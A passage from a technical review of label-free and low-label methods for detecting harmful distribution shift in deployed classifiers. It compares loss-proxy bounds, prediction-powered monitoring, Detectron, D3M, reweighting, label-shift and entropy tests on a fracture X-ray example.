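Re-scoring the calibration set after every update takes a lot of compute. With 1,000 calibration examples and batches of 32, the model makes about 31 extra predictions for every test photograph. The operator also has to keep labelled source data available throughout deployment, which a hospital's privacy rules may not allow.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried 100 calibration examples, which reduces the extra work to about three predictions per photograph and barely changed either bound. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which widens the margin on the source risk from 6 to 19 points. For the fracture classifier, using 100 examples would widen each of the two source margins from 4.3 to 13.6 points. The flagged rate needed for an alarm would rise from 28.6 to about 47 percent, before adding the stream's own margin.

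They also suggest recalibrating less often, either at fixed intervals or after a rise in the estimated risk. Re-scoring 1,000 examples after every tenth batch takes about as much compute as re-scoring 100 after every batch, and it doesn't widen the margins. Between recalibrations, however, λ becomes outdated as the model's confidence changes.

False alarms are also harmful, because the algorithm stops adapting after an alarm and withholds the predictions for that batch. If none of the 20 runs on unshifted ImageNet raised an alarm, and the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate there is probably below 14 percent, under the 20 percent limit set by α. But the runs share one network and one collection of photographs, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate deployments.

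The limit also covers only one run of the monitor. If the hospital restarts the monitor after each reset or at the start of each year, the limit applies to each run separately. Over five independent runs, each with the full 0.2 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67 percent.

If the model adapts during deployment, the hospital can respond to an alarm by restoring the original parameters, which takes less work than retraining. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* found that lowering the threshold for resets improved long-term performance, even though it caused more resets of models that were adapting correctly. An operator who resets the model can therefore accept a higher α than one who retrains it.

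### Comparing with the unadapted model

The alarm compares the adapted model's risk on the stream with the original model's risk on source data, so it cannot show whether adaptation is helping. Suppose the portable machine raises the original classifier's error rate from 10 to 32 percent, and adaptation brings it down to 20. The alarm is correct, because the limit is 15 percent. But if the hospital then goes back to the original classifier, the error rate returns to 32 percent. In another hospital, adaptation could raise the error rate from 10 to 14 percent on X-rays that the original classifier classifies accurately, and no alarm would be due because 14 percent is under the limit.

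Running a frozen copy alongside the adapting model can reveal changes in the data that the model has already adapted to. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting models that predict 96 steps ahead and adapt once the true values arrive. After a lasting change in the data, the adapting model's errors returned to normal within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. A risk monitor on the adapting model should not raise an alarm after this recovery, even though the data have changed.

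Their monitor also raised an alarm in all 135 runs without added corruption, at a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.05. It tests whether the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation without any change, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The alarm of Schirmer and colleagues does not require exchangeability, but it assumes that inputs are independent, which is false when a hospital X-rays the same wrist several times.

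In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the updated model's risk minus the original model's risk on the new data, and accept an update only if the bound is negative. Unless some new labels are available, the bound needs an assumption about how the relation between inputs and labels has changed, as does any label-free alarm.

The method accepted the update in all 1,000 repetitions of a simulation where updating made the model worse on source data but much better on the new data. It rejected every update on records of forest cover from different regions, where always adapting would have raised the risk by up to 2.75 percentage points. It also rejected every update of deep networks on noisy photographs, but the bound was too loose to be informative in that case because one of its terms alone averaged 45.9 percentage points.

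## Other ways to raise an alarm with few or no labels

A loss-proxy bound needs an assumption about false flags that nobody can check without labels from the stream. Other monitors avoid this assumption by using a few labels, testing something other than the error rate, or assuming a particular kind of shift.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Suppose the hospital can diagnose a small random sample of its new X-rays. It could run the labelled alarm on that sample alone, but prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method by Zhang and colleagues, also uses the undiagnosed X-rays. A second model, the labeller, predicts a label for every X-ray. The monitor scores the deployed classifier against these synthetic labels, then uses the diagnosed X-rays to correct the result.

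At step k, the hospital has n diagnosed X-rays and N undiagnosed ones. With z for the loss against the true label and z̃ for the loss against the synthetic label, the estimated risk is

R̂_k = (η/N) Σ_j z̃_j + (1/n) Σ_i (z_i − η z̃_i)

where j runs over the undiagnosed X-rays, i runs over the diagnosed ones, and η ≥ 0 sets how far the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Both groups come from the same distribution, so z̃ has the same expected value in each. The expected estimate is therefore η E[z̃] + R_k − η E[z̃] = R_k.

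For example, a stream might have five equally common kinds of X-ray, two of which, A and B, the classifier misreads. The hospital diagnoses one X-ray per step, η is 1, and there are so many undiagnosed X-rays that their average synthetic loss is practically exact. The table shows the estimate for each X-ray the hospital might diagnose.

| Diagnosed X-ray | True loss | Synthetic loss, good labeller | Estimate | Synthetic loss, bad labeller | Estimate |
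|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both estimates average 0.4, the true error rate, even though the bad labeller is wrong about every X-ray. Its mistakes enter the formula twice with opposite signs and cancel, so the method needs no assumption about the labeller's quality. Quality affects only the spread of the estimates. Their variance is 0.16 with the good labeller and 0.96 with the bad one, compared with 0.24 for the true losses alone.

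The monitor then uses these estimates in place of the observed losses in the labelled alarm, with the same false-alarm guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues show that the variance is lowest at

η = Cov(z, z̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(z̃))

and estimate this value from the previous 60 steps. Using only earlier data keeps the estimate unbiased. In the table, the best η is 0.75 for the good labeller. For the bad one the covariance is negative, so the best permitted value is zero, which gives the labelled alarm again.

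A lower variance does not always bring an earlier alarm, because synthetic labels widen the range of possible estimates to between −η and 1 + η, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this. Suppose the labeller contradicts the fracture classifier on 20 of every 100 portable X-rays, including 18 of the 32 that the classifier misreads, and the hospital diagnoses one X-ray in 16. If the alarm line is at 30 percent, 2 points below the true error rate, the approximate formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a delay of about 1,480 steps with synthetic labels and 2,010 without. With the line at 19.3 percent, the delay is about 69 steps with synthetic labels and 65 without. Synthetic labels therefore help most when the error rate is only slightly above the alarm line.

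The diagnosed X-rays must be a random sample of the stream. If the hospital diagnoses only flagged X-rays, the correction comes from a group with far more errors than usual, which biases the estimate.

### Experiments with one label per step

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, question answering and a radio receiver. In the first two, each step had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones.

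The label-free alarm never fired in the image test. An alarm using only the labelled photographs fired at around step 800, 200 steps after the running error crossed its limit. The prediction-powered alarm, with a much deeper network as the labeller, fired at around step 760. So most of the advantage over the label-free alarm came from the single label per step, and the 15 unlabelled photographs shortened the delay by about a fifth.

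The deployed model can also provide its own labels, though not with 0-1 loss, because its synthetic loss would always be zero. With Brier loss, the alarm fired at around step 760 in this set-up, compared with step 790 using labels alone.

In the second experiment, the deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered benchmark questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. A second language model, the judge, supplied the synthetic labels. From step 200, the stream included harder questions that a third model had failed. The running error crossed its limit at step 280, and the alarm fired at around step 500, compared with 530 without the judge.

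Alarms came earlier with a stronger judge. With the adaptive η, the average alarm time was step 509 for the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the weakest judge brought almost no benefit, and the average alarm time was step 528. In runs without a harmful shift, the share of false alarms stayed below its target throughout.

The third experiment simulated a base station that decodes signals from a phone. Labels are easy to get here because the phone can send pilot symbols that the base station knows in advance. Each step had one pilot symbol and 32 data symbols, which the decoder labelled itself. As the angle of the incoming signal changed, the decoder made more errors, and the prediction-powered alarm detected this earlier on average than an alarm based on pilots alone. The paper gives these alarm times only in a plot.

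When labels arrive only at every k-th step, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps in between. Those steps again require the assumption about false flags. The hospital could avoid this assumption by making each step long enough to include at least one diagnosed X-ray.

If the hospital diagnoses one X-ray in 16, it needs about 3,000 X-rays from the portable machine to collect the 190 diagnoses that the labelled alarm requires. The label-free alarm needs about 880 or 17,800 X-rays, depending on how the hospital estimates the source rates. A good proxy can therefore raise an alarm sooner than scarce labels can, but the hospital still needs diagnoses to check whether the alarm is right.

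### Models trained to disagree

Even without labels from the stream, a monitor can test whether the training data determine the correct predictions there. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which looks for other classifiers that fit the training data as well as the deployed one but make different predictions on the new inputs. If such classifiers are easy to find, any correct predictions the deployed classifier makes on those inputs may be due to luck.

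The test takes a batch of unlabelled inputs and works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to predict the labels of the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the batch. The weight on the batch is so small that contradicting the model on every input in it is worth less than one correct training prediction.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two models now disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat this up to five times.
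3. Compute the share of the batch that at least one new classifier contradicted.
4. Raise an alarm if this share exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from 100 source batches of the same size, for which the same training has been run in advance.

Ginsberg and colleagues assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given an input does not. They tested Detectron on batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. With 10 tissue images from hospitals outside the training data, it detected the shift in 97 percent of runs, compared with 42 percent for the best existing method. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, it detected the shift in 37 percent of runs with 10 photographs and 83 percent with 50.

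Those batches are much smaller than a loss-proxy bound usually needs. But the deployed models did worse on the new data in all three benchmarks, so the results measure only power. The 5 percent limit on false alarms applies to batches from the source distribution, and the benchmarks contain no benign shifts on which to measure the false-alarm rate.

Detectron also needs the training data throughout deployment and has to train new models for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a test that needs less computation because it replaces this training with random sampling. Its classifier has a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a probability distribution over the logits instead of a single value for each. In each of K rounds, D3M draws a set of logits for every input in the batch, converts them into class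 probabilities and draws a label from those probabilities. It computes the share of the batch on which each round's labels differ from the model's own predictions, and keeps the largest share. It raises an alarm if this share exceeds a high percentile of the same statistic on held-out source batches.

D3M draws the labels from class probabilities, so the probability that a drawn label contradicts the prediction is one minus the predicted class's average probability in those draws. The test is therefore close to averaging the loss proxy that takes the least compute and comparing the result with that proxy's values on source data. It has the same weakness, since a confidently wrong classifier produces few contradictions.

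On unchanged data, each batch has about an α chance of raising a false alarm. When the data change, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M is robust to benign shifts and detects harmful ones from a finite number of inputs, given assumptions about the shift and the true labelling. In a summary, they explain informally that the central condition is that disagreement tracks deterioration if a covariate shift caused the deterioration. The new definition of a fracture does not meet this condition.

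The limit α also applies to a single batch, not to the whole deployment. A hospital that tests an independent batch every week with α = 0.05 has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift.

D3M's detection rates were similar to Detectron's:

| Benchmark | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
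| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Tissue images | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The comparison is probably biased towards D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues set α to 0.10, but their figures for Detectron are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a level of 0.05. D3M's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for heart disease at 50 inputs.

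Nguyen and colleagues did include a benign shift, in records from general internal medicine wards. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, but tests that measure the distance between distributions often did. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients over 85 into the test data. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew. A monitor should behave this way, but the evidence comes from one benign shift and one harmful one.

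### Detectron against the loss-proxy alarm

Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own alarm on data from the health survey NHANESI. They generated shifts as in their earlier experiments, with no shift in the first 1,300 inputs, and gave both methods batches of increasing size.

| Inputs | Detectron: power | Detectron: false discovery proportion | Loss-proxy alarm: power | Loss-proxy alarm: false discovery proportion |
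|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 8,593 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Detectron's high power means little here, because it apparently fired on nearly every stream, whether or not the shift was harmful. About 40 percent of the shifts in the main NHANESI experiment were harmful. If the share was the same in this experiment, an alarm that fired on every stream would also have a false discovery proportion of 0.60.

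However, the results for smaller batches raise doubts about the set-up. Before any shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs with batches of 100 inputs, and in 1,493 with batches of 1,000. A test calibrated to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on source batches should have raised about 85 in each case. Either the calibration did not work in this experiment, or the early inputs differed from the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and Ginsberg and colleagues had designed Detectron for batches of 100 inputs or fewer. An independent comparison with correct calibration would be more informative.

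Amoukou and colleagues also describe how a benign shift can cause disagreement even when the calibration works. In their example, the deployed model is a straight line that separates two classes of points perfectly. The points then move to the right, where the line still classifies all of them correctly. But a tilted line can also separate the original points perfectly and classify many of the new ones differently. Detectron finds the tilted line and raises an alarm, although the deployed model has made no errors.

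That alarm is false if it is meant to report a higher error rate, but it correctly indicates that the training data do not determine the answers for the new points. The hospital might want to know this about the X-rays from the sports clinic.

### Assuming the kind of shift

An assumption about the shift can make the error rate itself computable. Under covariate shift, every input keeps its expected loss, so only the mix of inputs matters. The hospital can reweight its calibration examples to match the new mix:

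R_k = E_0[w(x) z], where w(x) = P_k(x) / P_0(x)

Suppose the monitor flags 40 percent of X-rays instead of 12, only because difficult cases of familiar kinds have become more common. Each flagged calibration example gets a weight of 40/12 and every other example a weight of 60/88. The source errors, 7 flagged and 3 unflagged per 100 X-rays, then give

7 × 40/12 + 3 × 60/88 ≈ 25 percent

This is the true error rate for that shift, whereas the loss-proxy bound was 35 percent. But the calculation requires source examples of every kind of new input. If no calibration X-ray resembles those from the sports clinic, there is nothing to reweight. Estimating w for whole images is also much harder than counting two groups.

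Label shift is the reverse assumption that the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The classifier then keeps its error rate within each class, so the hospital needs to work out only the new proportions.

Suppose that 12 percent of source X-rays show a fracture, and that the classifier misreads 32 percent of these and 7 percent of the others, for an overall error rate of 10 percent. It now reports a fracture in 31.4 percent of X-rays. If π′ is the new share of fractures, then

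0.68π′ + 0.07(1 − π′) = 0.314

so π′ is 0.40. The error rate is 0.40 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.07 = 17 percent, above the limit of 15.

If the assumption is wrong, the calculation gives the wrong answer. The portable machine could also lead the classifier to report fractures in 31.4 percent of X-rays while the true share stayed at 12 percent and the error rate was 32 percent. The calculation would again give 17 percent.

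If label shift holds, a monitor can identify the class proportions without labels. Evans and G'Sell (2021) use this in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* to detect changes as inputs arrive. Their example is dengue, a viral infection that doctors often misdiagnose. In an outbreak, more patients have dengue, but the symptoms of those who have it stay the same. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that a monitor can identify without labels.

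Their test compares how likely each input is after and before the change. With s(x) for the classifier's probability of the positive class and π for its share before the change, label shift makes this ratio a linear function of s(x):

ratio(x) = (π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)) s(x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

One version of the test keeps a running score C, which starts at 1. After each input, it replaces C with max(1, C) × ratio(x). The alarm fires when C reaches a set level. When the test is set to detect a rise in fractures from 12 to 40 percent, an X-ray with s = 0.9 roughly triples the score, and one with s = 0.05 reduces it by 19 percent. If π′ is unknown, Evans and G'Sell average over a range of possible values and use only a window of recent inputs.

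The existing classifier provides everything the test needs, and the detection delay is provably close to the shortest possible if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The test controls the average time to a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one. But it detects a change in the class proportions, which may not be harmful. If fractures rise to 20 percent of X-rays, the alarm will eventually fire even though the error rate is 12 percent, which is within the hospital's tolerance. Doctors may want such an alarm for dengue, because an outbreak matters even if the classifier's error rate stays acceptable.

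### Testing for a change in entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) monitors the entropy of the model's predictions with a betting test. The gambler's wealth grows if the entropies on the stream no longer follow their source distribution. The test needs no assumption about false flags, because its null hypothesis concerns only the entropies, which the monitor can observe.

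For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover the error rate. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a change in such a statistic need not be harmful. The healed cracks would raise the entropy and trigger an alarm even though the error rate was still acceptable. The new definition of a fracture would triple the errors without changing the entropy. A fall in entropy can also trigger the test, even if the cause is clearer images that make the classifier more confident.

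The table compares the methods. All of them except Detectron and D3M can update their result with every new input or small batch.

| Method | Labels needed | Main assumption | Quantity tested | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-proxy bound | Source only | False flags rise by no more than the misses | Lower bound on the running risk | False alarm when most new flags are correct predictions |
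| Prediction-powered monitoring | Source, plus a few from the stream | Labelled inputs are a random sample | Running risk | Late alarm when labels are scarce |
| Detectron | Training data, kept during deployment | Covariate shift | Disagreement with models trained to disagree | False alarm on unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right |
| D3M | Training data, before deployment only | Covariate shift, with further conditions | Disagreement with randomly drawn labels | No alarm when the model is confidently wrong |
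| Reweighting | Source only | Covariate shift, with every kind of input in the source data | Risk | Wrong estimate for new kinds of input |
| Label-shift test | Source only | Inputs within each class stay the same | Class proportions | Alarm for a harmless change in proportions |
| Entropy test | None beyond training | None about errors | Distribution of predictive entropy | Alarm for a harmless change in confidence |
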